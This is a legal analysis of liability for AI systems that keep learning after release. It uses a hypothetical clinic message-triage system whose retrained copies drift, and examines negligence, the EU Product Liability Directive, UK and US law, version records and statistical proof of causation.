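In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, as parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". The model's behaviour can therefore change within a single conversation without any update. Someone harmed in a long conversation after that August can cite this statement to argue that OpenAI knew of the danger and should have warned users or limited such conversations, regardless of what it knew when Adam was using ChatGPT.

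OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. American courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove that the defendant was careless before it, partly because allowing this would discourage repairs. They may admit evidence of the repair for another purpose, such as showing that it was possible if the defendant denies this. The rule further reassures developers that fixing a fault won't be held against them, though its scope varies between states and it often doesn't apply to strict liability claims.

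### Standards and custom as evidence

In any of these disputes, the court will ask what other careful companies were doing. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed 107 reported American decisions that discuss industry standards, many of them about ordinary equipment such as ladders and vehicles. Courts rarely treated compliance with a standard as conclusive proof of care, or non-compliance as sufficient proof of carelessness. The sample is not comprehensive, and ChatGPT wrote the first draft of the survey from the researchers' notes and outlines, so the general pattern is more reliable than the account of any single case.

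The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which tugboats without radio receivers missed a storm warning. Few tugs carried radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners negligent, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the available technology. A message company that never compares its clinics' clearing rates therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that its competitors don't compare theirs either.

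A standard also has to fit the defendant and the risk. A standard for how hospitals supervise AI may offer little guidance on how a software company should retrain its models. Under the EU AI Act, a provider that follows certain approved standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but Hurwitz and Lu point out that this presumption does not settle a claim for compensation. A few American states go further and presume that a product is not defective if it complies with particular government standards.

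Choi thinks courts should consider giving AI developers more deference than this. Courts judge doctors and lawyers by customary care, so these professionals are liable only if they depart from an accepted practice in their profession. If the profession is divided, following a respectable minority is enough. Choi argues that this standard may suit AI because practices are changing quickly and no single idea of reasonable care fits every kind of developer. Experts would still have to explain in court what the custom was, and developers would still be liable for practices that nobody defends.

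*AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) favours strict liability for now, while the field is still developing, because society can still manage without AI and so loses less if liability discourages its use. As AI becomes essential, courts would move to customary care where experts disagree and to ordinary reasonable care where they agree. Choi expects more agreement than in conventional software, since there are relatively few commercial developers and they use similar methods. But the early standards are vague. In the best-known American framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology notes a lack of consensus on how to measure the risks.

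American courts seem unlikely to adopt customary care for AI soon. Hurwitz and Lu found little sign of deference to custom in their cases, and observe that AI engineers have no licensing body that can discipline them as a medical board disciplines doctors. Custom also deserves respect mainly because it reflects long experience of what goes wrong, and a practice that a few companies adopted recently has little experience behind it. For the message system, expert disagreement might excuse the choice of one retraining method over another, but not the release of 450 versions without testing any of them.

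### When custom changes within months

Suppose ten companies sell message systems. In January two of them test every retrained copy before release, by June five do, and by October nine do. In January, industry custom would support the message company's decision not to test. In June it would be evenly divided, and in October it would count heavily against the company. A trial might take place three years later, when jurors can hardly imagine a company not testing every copy.

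Fathom, an advocacy group, argues that this makes lawsuits a poor way to set standards for AI. Juries without technical expertise judge decisions made years earlier, and by then the field has changed too much for their verdicts to guide anyone. Fathom wants experts to update the standards constantly instead. That would help companies know what to do, but somebody would still have to decide whether the experts had been too slow or too lenient, as the tugboat owners were.

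Courts already partly answer this by distinguishing what a company knew from what it could have done. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts may accept a standard published after the event as evidence that a precaution was feasible, but the standard does not by itself prove what the industry knew earlier. If an industry body published a testing standard in September, the patient could use it to show that the company could have tested the June copy. To show that a reasonable company would have tested it, the patient would need other evidence, such as the five competitors already testing in June.

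Hosting shortens the time a company can reasonably take to catch up. A kettle maker that learns of a safer switch can put it into new kettles but isn't expected to rebuild the old ones, whereas the message company can give all 50 clinics a new check on the same day. It still need not copy every competitor at once, and Choi notes that a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research. A sensible court would allow more time for a precaution that is expensive, hard to reverse or little tested. Comparing clearing rates is none of these, so a delay of several months would be difficult to justify.

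### A procedure for the message system

The right response depends on how likely a copy is to have got worse, and on what each response would cost if it hasn't. On the earlier figures, a copy that has fallen to 85% misses four extra urgent messages a month. If one miss in 20 causes an injury costing $500,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a month.

Suppose the company warns the clinic and asks its staff to read unmarked messages as soon as they arrive, rather than by the end of the day, and this costs $1,000 a month in lost time. If the warning prevents the extra injuries, it is worth giving whenever the chance of a real decline is above 1%. With the alarm set at five misses, about one alarm in 30 is real, or about 3%, so the company should warn the clinic after one alarm. Each clinic would receive a false warning about once every 21 months, which is probably rare enough for staff to keep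 taking warnings seriously.

Restoring the January version needs stronger evidence, because it discards whatever the copy has usefully learned. Suppose that restoring it unnecessarily causes one extra miss a month, or $25,000 of expected harm. If *p* is the chance that the copy has really got worse, restoring is worthwhile when:

*p* × $100,000 > (1 − *p*) × $25,000

This is true when *p* is above 20%, so one alarm isn't enough. The company can quickly learn more by running both versions on the same old messages. Suppose it uses 80 urgent messages from before the clinic bought the system, and the January version marks 76 while the June copy marks 68. The January version marks nine messages that the June copy misses, and the June copy marks one that the January version misses.

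If the two versions were equally good, a nine-to-one split in favour of January would occur about 1% of the time. If the June version were worse, and the January version usually won nine in ten disagreements, the same split would occur about 39% of the time. The result is about 40 times as likely if the June version is worse. This raises the odds of a real decline from 1 to 29 to about 40 to 29, or a probability of 58%. The company should restore the January version, and it could have done all of this in the first week of July.

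| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| One alarm, with no known cause | Warn the clinic and compare versions |
| An earlier version does clearly better on the same messages | Restore it and tell the clinic |
| Every version does badly on a new kind of message | Send those messages straight to staff until a new version passes its tests |
| Staff are using the system for something dangerous and untested | Block that use in every version |
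| No available version is safer than working without the system | Withdraw it, with enough notice for staff to take over |

The third row covers the clinic that introduced an online form. Restoring the January version would probably not help, because no earlier version had learned from messages sent through the form. Running the old and new versions on the same recent messages would show this, since both would do badly.

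Withdrawal is rarely the best choice if the company has kept its old versions. The January version misses two urgent messages a month, the receptionist working alone misses four, and the June copy misses six. Switching the system off is better than leaving the June copy in place, but worse than restoring the January version. It may be worse than these figures suggest if the receptionist has since moved to another job. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users objected. Their attachment did not make the model safe, but suddenly losing a system may harm people who depend on it.

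The dose questions need a different response. On 1 September the company should have blocked answers to dose questions at all 50 clinics, because every clinic had the same text box. A notice telling staff not to ask about doses would have been a poor substitute, because a busy staff member could overlook it.

None of these responses corrects errors the system has already made. Restoring the January version in July would not have found the urgent messages the clinic's copy missed in June. The company could have run the January version over June's unmarked messages and sent the clinic any it marked as urgent. It could also have given the clinic the 30 dose questions with the system's answers, so a clinician could check whether any patient was still taking the wrong dose.

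## Judging a changing system under strict product liability

The message company may persuade a court that it was careful if it quickly restores an earlier version. Care is no defence to a strict liability claim, but timing still matters because older laws usually judge a product as it was when the maker sold it.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), by contrast, makes manufacturers strictly liable for some defects that appear after sale, while they still control the product. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have to write it into their own laws. It covers products that first reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The original text accidentally left products first sold on that day under neither the old rules nor the new ones. The *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected this in May.

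Suppose the company releases the message system to 50 clinics in Germany in January 2027, and the two patients are harmed that October. The directive covers software, so they don't face the obstacle they would meet in England. They can claim for physical injury and for medically recognised psychological harm. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the clients of the insurance agent in Wilf-Townsend's example would have to rely on another law.

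### Learning, control and the date of judgement

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features after release. It also considers when the product was released or, if the manufacturer keeps control after release, when that control ends.

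Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control of a product if it supplies or modifies parts of it, including software updates, or allows somebody else to do so. It also has control if it is merely able to supply updates, so the message company can't escape liability by stopping its updates. This avoids a weakness in the UK taskforce's approach to negligence, under which sending safety updates makes a duty of care more likely. A manufacturer could still end its control by giving up the ability to update, for example by letting customers download a model's weights and run them on their own computers.

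The reference to the product leaving the manufacturer's control fits hosted software poorly, because such software may never leave. If the company runs the message system until 2032, it would make no sense to judge an injury in October 2027 by the system's state in 2032. The directive lists the moment the product leaves the manufacturer's control as only one circumstance among several, although Izquierdo Grau writes that the court must assess a learning product at that moment. The more sensible reading is that the court can examine the version that caused the injury, as long as the company still controlled it.

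Article 11 supports this reading. A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the cause was within its control and was software, an update, the lack of an update needed to maintain safety, or a substantial modification. The company therefore can't defend the October version by proving that the January version worked well.

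The reference to missing updates also helps patients when the model stays the same but its surroundings change, as at the clinic that introduced an online form. The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates. But if the system becomes unsafe without one, the company can't defend itself by showing that the system was safe at release. It can update the system, withdraw it or pay for the injuries.

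Under recital 32 of the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. Recitals explain the directive's articles but don't create separate rules. Abungu similarly argues that developers should not benefit from unpredictability they chose. A claimant must still prove a defect, but the manufacturer can't argue that a fault isn't its responsibility merely because the system learned it.

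### Defects that nobody could discover

A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge, including during the time the product was under its control, did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This is often called the development risk defence. The legal blog Product Law Perspective states that manufacturers can't use it for defects in software they control, but this seems to be a mistake, because Article 11(2) removes only the defence that the defect arose after release.

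The defence is narrow because it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the company knew. For the message system, a test on 400 urgent messages would have exposed the fault in the June copy, and a few questions about doses would probably have exposed the other fault. It doesn't matter that nobody ran these tests or what they would have cost, so a company that could use the Hand formula to justify not testing could still lose.

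In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered whether the defence covered a fault that no available test could find. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they could not identify the infected bags. The judge held that the defence, in its 1985 form, did not cover a known risk merely because nobody could find it in a particular bag. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a developer who knows that retraining sometimes damages a model could not rely on the difficulty of finding the damaged copy. The defence would then be useful mainly for kinds of failure that were new to science.

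Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances. Finland's draft law does so, while Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands and several others are keeping it, sometimes with exceptions (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). A developer could therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany for the same undiscoverable fault.

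### Generative AI and learning products

Izquierdo Grau regards control as the main justification for holding manufacturers liable for what their products learn. A product may learn from outdated data, choose badly between possible actions, or perform a new function poorly. The manufacturer or AI provider can correct the data, improve the algorithm, or prepare the product for its new function, but the injured person usually can't do any of these things.

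This is a strong argument. In the message system example, the company can restore the January version or stop retraining on cleared flags, so it makes sense for the company to bear the cost of injuries. The argument is weaker when a maker can technically send updates but has no practical way to learn of the fault, though the directive's definition of control covers that case too.

Izquierdo Grau also argues that the directive's reference to continued learning should apply specifically to generative AI, on the ground that other AI cannot change its characteristics after release. This is doubtful because most generative models have fixed weights after release, while Bosch's maintenance models and MVTec's inspection software learn new conditions and are not chatbots or image generators. Article 7 refers to "any ability" to continue learning, which gives no reason to exclude them. A court should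 ask whether the product changed, regardless of the kind of output it produces.

The provision on learning is also of limited help with the dose answers. The January version could already give them, so the system did not learn a new ability when staff began to ask. The patient would do better to rely on a different part of Article 7, which requires courts to consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use.

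### Hosted chatbots and information

In Izquierdo Grau's example, a user with a fever asks a chatbot for medical advice and is harmed by the answer. The maker of the user's phone isn't liable under the directive, which seems right. But Izquierdo Grau also suggests that AI systems should normally count as parts of a physical product, and leaves out some AI systems that companies supply as an online service.

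That exclusion is hard to reconcile with recital 13. Under the recital, software can be a product on its own, and it is a product however the maker supplies it, including through the cloud or as a service. The recital also treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. A company that hosts a chatbot can't escape the directive merely because its customers use the chatbot through a browser.

The recital gives the company another argument, because it says that information is not a product. The EU's highest court had already reached a similar result in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The company could argue that, in the same way, showing a wrong dose on a screen does not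 make its product defective.

The comparison isn't exact, because a person wrote the newspaper's advice, while the message system generates an answer each time it runs, and under recital 13 software can cause damage through its execution. The directive also covers the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system, so a product can't always be excluded just because it harms someone through information. The better view is that a system that computes a dose badly can be defective, but a court could reasonably disagree. The unmarked message is an easier case, since the software's function is to sort messages.

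### Progress in the member states

Four days before the deadline, many states had still not passed their national laws. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken earlier steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no public progress.

Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) says the law covers apps and AI systems from 9 December. In Austria, public consultation on the draft ended in November, but as of 4 December the government had not sent a bill to parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

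The delay affects injured people because one private party cannot sue another directly under a directive. A patient in a state without a new law would have to rely on the old one, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the old law's wording allows. If that fails, the patient may be able to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

### A system released before December 2026

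Suppose the company released the message system in January 2026 and kept retraining it, and a patient is harmed in April 2027. The directive keeps the old rules for products that reached the market before 9 December 2026. Those rules don't clearly cover software on its own, and they let a manufacturer escape liability for defects that arose after release. The patient would therefore want the court to treat the system as a newer product, so that the directive's new rules apply.

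Under recitals 39 and 40 of the European Union's new rules, a product counts as new after a *substantial* modification, including one made by an update or by an AI system's continuous learning. The new product reaches the market when the change is actually made. Under recital 58, smaller updates do not restart the time limit, which suggests that they do not create a new product either. Product Law Perspective suggests that a later "substantial modification or update" can bring an old product under the new rules, but its reference to updates is too broad.

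Under the directive, product safety law, such as the AI Act, determines which changes are substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial when it both alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

| Event in February 2027 | Rules that probably apply |
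|---|---|
| A routine retraining leaves a clinic's copy at 95% | The old rules |
| A retraining causes an unforeseen fall from 95% to 85% | The new rules, from the date of that retraining |
| An update adds a dose calculator that the risk assessment never mentioned | The new rules, from the date of the update |
| A new clinic buys the system for the first time | The new rules for that clinic's copy |

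The last row follows from the usual approach in EU product law, which treats each item separately. A kettle first sold in 2027 is a new product even if its design dates from 2020. What counts as a separate item is less clear when customers share one hosted program, but each clinic here has its own copy. Two patients harmed on the same day at different clinics could therefore have claims under different laws.

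Gradual decline is harder to date. Suppose a copy catches 95% of urgent messages in October 2026 and loses one percentage point each month. No single retraining changes much, but the definition refers to the product's *original* performance, so the court should add the changes together. If it regards a fall of five points as substantial, the new product dates from March 2027, when the copy reaches 90%. The patient harmed in April could use the new rules, but one harmed in February could not. The directive does not specify whether five points is the right threshold.

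The reference to the first risk assessment also has the strange effect of favoring companies that predicted a decline. If the company predicted in January 2026 that retraining might reduce a copy's accuracy to 85%, the fall may not count as substantial, and the old rules would continue to apply. A company that had predicted nothing would come under the stricter rules. Courts can limit this advantage by rejecting vague predictions, such as a statement that performance may vary.

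### The ten-year limit

An injured person normally has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. Article 17 adds a separate limit of ten years from the date the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period.

If the company releases the message system on 15 January 2027, the period for the first 50 copies ends on 15 January 2037. Suppose the company releases a bad update in February 2037 and a patient is harmed in March. The faulty version is only a month old, but the patient has no claim under the directive unless that update, or an earlier one within the previous ten years, was a substantial modification. The patient could still sue in negligence. A patient at a clinic that first bought the system in 2032 would have until 2042.

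Recital 57 justifies the limit on the grounds that products age and safety standards rise. This is persuasive for a kettle, which its maker can't improve after selling it, but much less so for software that its maker replaces every month. The limit does give manufacturers and insurers an end date for liability, but a company still running a system has little reason to complain that it has had no chance to deal with the old risks.

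Izquierdo Grau proposes that the ten-year period should start when the product leaves the manufacturer's control. This would suit learning systems better, but it is hard to find support for it in the directive. Article 17 gives two starting dates, release and substantial modification, and the legislators used the idea of control elsewhere but not here. Izquierdo Grau also accepts that ten years may be long enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. That is true of many products, but a hosted service can keep the same name and customers for decades while its maker replaces everything inside it.

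The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes improvements to European law, suggested a narrower exception, which legislators did not adopt. As Izquierdo Grau describes it, the ten-year limit would have applied to harm caused by machine learning only if the manufacturer proved that the defect was already in the product at release. The purpose seems fair, because people may have had only a month to discover a defect that the system has just learned, rather than the ten years they have had to discover one that was there from the start.

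Under the proposal, a company sued in 2037 would have had an odd incentive to prove that its product had always been defective. The message company might have succeeded by arguing that the real defect was its decision in 2027 to retrain on unreviewed clicks, and that the missed messages in 2037 were only a result. Recital 32 supports that argument because it traces unexpected behaviour back to the product's design. A simpler rule would start a new period with each released version, at least where that version introduced the fault.

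### The United Kingdom

In Great Britain, pure software probably remains outside the Consumer Protection Act 1987 while the Law Commission reviews the Act. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new directive by the EU's deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. A patient in Belfast may therefore have a strict liability claim over hosted software when a patient in Liverpool does not.

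Even if Parliament extends the 1987 Act to software, the Act's focus on the time of supply will raise a second problem for learning systems. Courts must consider the time when the producer supplied the product, and the producer has a defence if the defect did not exist then. The maker of a bedside monitor containing the message system's model could argue that the monitor was safe when the hospital bought it. The patient could reply that the maker supplied a new product with each update, or that the ability to learn bad habits was a defect from the start. Parliament could avoid this dispute by adopting the EU's rule on control when it changes the definition of a product.

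### The United States

American courts usually judge a product's design at the time of sale. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, the product must have been defective when the seller sold or distributed it. Many states still follow an older version, under which the seller is liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. A developer might argue that months of retraining on a clinic's corrections counts as a substantial change.

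The patient has a good answer, since the company built the retraining into the product it sold. Under the *Restatement (Third)*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced its foreseeable risks. The patient can argue that the January design should have included a review of cleared flags. The result is much the same as under recital 32, although the patient has to show what the company should have done instead. If the fault came from a mistake in one later update, the claim would be weaker, and the patient would have to persuade the court that the update was a new product.

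A court will reach these questions only if it accepts that the software is a product. In *Garcia*, the judge allowed product liability claims about the design of the Character.AI app, but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed. That distinction would help the patient whose message went unmarked more than the patient who received a wrong dose.

A proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, would classify AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to its Judiciary Committee. As introduced, the bill would let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer that substantially modified a system could also be liable. The sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress does not pass it before the current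 term ends in early January 2027.

Even if the law classified AI as a product, a court would still have to decide which version to judge. The bill's design claim also depends on foreseeable risks and reasonable alternatives, so for many injuries it would resemble negligence. The bill's main benefit for patients would be to replace the states' differing answers with a uniform starting point.

### The safety people are entitled to expect

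Strict liability removes one part of the foreseeability problem. The patient whose message went unmarked doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the staff's habit, or that the company should have noticed it by July. But under the directive, the patient must still show that the system was less safe than people were entitled to expect. The parties can dispute what people were entitled to expect, just as they could dispute how to describe the harm in negligence.

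A person might expect the system to catch 95% of urgent messages, as the company advertised. The troubled clinic's copy clearly falls short of that. The patient should rely on the advertised figure rather than on the decline alone, because under Article 7(3) a product isn't defective merely because a better version exists. If the company had advertised 80%, a fall from 95% to 85% would be much weaker evidence.

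A stricter expectation is that the system will catch every urgent message. Under the directive, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage has failed to do so, and recital 33 gives a smoke alarm as an example. People would not accept an alarm that missed one fire in 20. In the hepatitis case, the judge held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood even though doctors knew some of it was infected. Similarly, the clinics knew the message system missed 5% of urgent messages, but their patients probably did not.

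The choice makes a large difference to what the company pays. On the earlier figures, the clinics together miss 104 urgent messages a month, and one miss in 20 causes an injury costing $500,000. If every miss shows a defect, the company owes:

104 × 1/20 × $500,000 = $2.6 million a month

If the vendor pays only for the four extra urgent messages missed at the troubled clinic, it owes $100,000. To cover the larger sum, it would have to charge each clinic an extra $52,000 a month. Most clinics would presumably go back to relying on receptionists, who miss twice as many urgent messages as the January version.

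A court should therefore be reluctant to treat the message system like a smoke alarm. English judges have already moved away from the approach in the hepatitis case. In *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), where part of an artificial hip broke, the judge weighed the design's benefits against its risks and found no defect. But a court that weighs the message system this way will ask whether 95% was good enough and whether a practical alternative would have done better. A negligence court would ask much the same about the product, though it would also consider what the company knew and how carefully it acted.

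A claim that the retraining method was defective would avoid some of this argument. Under recital 30, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proved defective. The copies perform differently, so a low score at one clinic is weak evidence about the other 49, but all the copies learn from cleared flags by the same method. If the court found that method defective, patients at other clinics could use the finding, although they would still have to show that the defect caused their injuries.

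Foreseeability matters more explicitly for the wrong dose, because the court considers how people could reasonably be expected to use the system. Under Recital 31, that use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A notice telling clinic staff not to ask about doses would therefore give the company limited protection. The 30 questions that the engineer found on 1 September are useful evidence of how staff behaved, but the date matters less than in negligence, because the patient doesn't have to show that the company knew of the questions or should have known.

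## Tracing the harm to a change and dividing responsibility

The patient has to prove what caused the injury under both negligence and strict liability. This is difficult for the unmarked message, because even the January version missed some urgent messages. The company could admit that its retraining was careless but argue that the system would have missed this message without the retraining.

### The records that identify a version

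To test that argument, an expert has to rebuild the system as it was on the day in October when it missed the message, which requires more than the model's weights.

| Record | What it shows | Who usually has it | How it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | What the model had learned | The company | The next retraining overwrites them |
| Instructions and tools | What the developer told the model to do | The company, sometimes the clinic | Somebody edits them and keeps no copy |
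| Memory | Which stored facts reached the model | The company or the clinic | Entries change or expire |
| Input | The exact text the model received | The clinic, and the company if it logs requests | Somebody deletes it for privacy, or nobody logs it |
| Software and hardware settings | How the computer ran the model | Whoever hosts the system | A routine upgrade replaces them |
| Update history | Which version ran at which clinic, and when | The company | Nobody writes it down |

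Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, rank such evidence by how quickly it disappears. The full text that reaches a model is usually lost after the request unless somebody logs it, while weights and training data last much longer. But the lasting evidence usually belongs to the developer, so the people who first notice the harm can rarely get access to it.

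In their hypothetical example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine the training data and trace the fault with high confidence. The firm has only its own logs and reaches a less certain conclusion. An outside regulator can show little except that the assistant behaved badly, and then learns that the provider has already updated the model. The message company, the clinic and the patient are in much the same positions as the provider, the firm and the regulator.

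Logs make it much easier to find the cause of an incident. *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) reports simulations in which investigators never found the cause without records of inputs and outputs, but found it 37% of the time with partial records and 79% with complete ones. Complete records still left about a fifth of cases unexplained, and real incidents may be harder or easier to trace.

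Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want a reliable, dated record that shows which version produced each output. The message company could attach a version number and a digital fingerprint of the weights to every mark. A record made at the time is better evidence than a label the company supplies after a patient has sued. If a product relies on somebody else's model, the record should identify that model too, as a compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests.

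Keeping old versions need not be expensive. If each of the 450 retrained copies takes up 20 gigabytes and storage costs $0.02 per gigabyte a month, keeping them all would cost $180 a month. Patients' messages are harder to keep because they are private. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but an injured person often has three years to sue, so a company could lawfully delete the most useful log before anyone asks for it.

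### Replaying the message

With these records, the expert can run the patient's message through the October copy and an earlier version. If the October copy misses it and the earlier version marks it, the change caused the miss. If both miss it, the retraining didn't cause the injury.

The UK taskforce expects experts to use such experiments. A&O Shearman mention simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) describes experts reviewing prompts and trying different scenarios.

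The right version for comparison is the one the clinic would have been using if the company had taken care, which depends on what the company did wrong.

| The patient's complaint | What to compare with the October copy | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The company released the June copy without testing it | The May version | Yes, if the company kept it |
| The company ignored the complaint on 1 August | The version a careful company would have restored, probably January's | Yes, if the company kept it |
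| The company retrained on unreviewed clicks | A copy retrained only on corrections that a clinician had reviewed | No, so an expert would have to build it |

The third comparison is the least certain because the expert has to guess which cleared flags a clinician would have confirmed. A patient who can choose between complaints may therefore prefer one that relies on a version somebody has kept.

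### Why a replay may not settle the matter

Many models' output is partly random, so the same message can produce different answers. Developers can turn off the randomness, but the output may still vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures. If it adds 4 to 1,000 twice, it rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A busy system processes many requests together, and the order of its sums can depend on which other requests arrive at the same time.

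Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that repeating a run on mathematics problems with the same setup changed the text of fewer than 1% of answers. Replacing one piece of the software that runs the model changed the text of 39% to 55% of answers, depending on the model, even though the weights were identical. A company that keeps the weights but upgrades the software has therefore kept only part of the version.

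Changed wording often doesn't change the result. On one of Verma's models, the share of correct answers moved only from 90.2% to 92.6%. The message system either marks a message or doesn't, so tiny differences matter only when a message is close to the threshold. The insulin message in the toy model, for example, scored 0.984, just below the threshold of 1. Small differences matter more in a dose, where one changed digit could injure someone.

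Running the model with more precise arithmetic nearly removes the variation, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). But that run may not match what the clinic's system did that day. It is better to repeat the test under the original settings and count how often the model marks the patient's message. If the January version marks it in 90 of 100 runs, there is about a 90% chance that it would have marked the message in October. If it does so in only 40 runs, the patient has not shown that the change probably mattered.

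Replaying the same input many times can't make up for lost memory. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that some systems give different outputs for the same input because their internal state has changed. If the October copy had stored a note that this patient often wrote about minor problems, and the note has since expired, a thousand replays without it could all give misleading results.

The same researchers warn that a defendant might show its product behaving correctly in an almost identical situation, such as the same street in slightly different light. The message company could similarly reword the patient's message until the October copy marked it. That would be some evidence of how reliable the copy was, but very little evidence of why it missed the message the patient sent.

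### Proof from miss rates alone

If nobody kept the old version or the message, the patient may have only the two miss rates. At 95% accuracy, the system misses 5 of every 100 urgent messages. At 85%, it misses 15. If the drift fixed none of the original misses, 10 of the 15 are due to drift, so the probability that drift caused any one of them is:

(15 − 5) ÷ 15 ≈ 67%

English and American courts ordinarily ask whether something is more likely than not, so 67% is enough. If the copy had fallen only to 91%, it would miss nine messages, four of them (44%) because of drift, and the patient's claim would fail. Rates alone are enough only if the number of misses has more than doubled, which here means accuracy has fallen below 90%. An American appeals court applied the same arithmetic to a morning sickness drug in *Daubert v Merrell Dow* (1995), requiring evidence that the drug had more than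 doubled the risk of birth defects.

A patient who shows a 44% chance that negligence caused their injury usually gets nothing, rather than 44% of the compensation. In *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), a boy fell from a tree and a hospital failed to diagnose his hip injury for five days. The trial judge found a 75% chance that he would have been disabled even with a prompt diagnosis, and awarded him a quarter of the damages for the disability. The House of Lords overturned that award because the fall had probably caused the disability.

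This rule can protect a company that does widespread but moderate harm. If all 50 copies fell to 91%, the clinics would together miss 180 urgent messages a month instead of 100. If one miss in 20 causes an injury, the drift would injure four more people every month, and none could prove from the rates that the drift was the cause. At 85%, the company could have to compensate every injured patient, including the third whose messages the January version would also have missed.

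The assumption that drift fixed none of the original misses favours the company. Suppose the copy at 91% caught one of the five messages that the January version missed. Only four of its nine misses would then be old ones, so five would be due to drift, or 56%, and the patient would succeed. Retraining often changes results in both directions, as the tests of driving software showed. In the July comparison on 80 old messages, the June copy missed 12, and the January version had marked nine of those. The share of misses due to drift is therefore 75%, whereas a calculation from the two versions' miss rates alone gives only 67%.

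The kind of message the patient sent can change the answer further. The troubled clinic's copy stopped marking one kind of message, and the January version would have marked about 95% of those. The drift almost certainly mattered if the patient's message was of that kind, and probably made no difference otherwise. The 67% is an average over both groups, and it would be odd to rely on it when somebody can read the message. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), several judges of the UK Supreme Court were wary of treating statistics alone as proof of what happened to one person.

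Replaying the actual message through the January version is even better evidence. If that version also misses the message, the patient at the clinic with 85% accuracy could lose a claim that would otherwise succeed. If it catches the message, a patient at a clinic with 91% accuracy could win a claim that would otherwise fail. A company whose copies had all fallen to 91% would therefore benefit from having deleted its old versions, unless the law addressed the missing evidence.

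### Missing records in English law

English courts can judge a claimant's evidence generously, and the defendant's critically, if the defendant's own breach of duty made the case hard to prove. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise on the company's ships had damaged his hearing, and the company had never measured the noise, though it should have. According to Mandagere, the UK taskforce thinks a court might take the same approach if an application developer failed to record inputs it should have recorded.

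Generosity toward the patient helps most in close cases. A patient who has a 44% chance based on the rates, and whose nurse remembers that the system used to mark such messages, might succeed against a company that had deleted the January version. A patient with no evidence probably would not. The patient must also show that the company should have kept the record. This is easier to show for weights that cost $180 a month to store than for years of private messages.

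The taskforce also discusses *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which several employers had exposed workers to asbestos and no one could show scientifically whose asbestos had caused the cancer. The House of Lords allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that a court might similarly relax the test for causation because AI is opaque.

Applying *Fairchild* to the message system would be a large step, since an expert with the right records could discover what happened. *Keefe* deals more directly with a deleted version, which is a gap in the evidence rather than a limit of science. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords limited each defendant's liability under *Fairchild* to its share of the risk, and Parliament reversed this only for mesothelioma, the cancer in both cases. If a court did apply *Fairchild* here, the patient with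 a 44% chance might therefore recover 44% of full compensation, which seems fairer than nothing.

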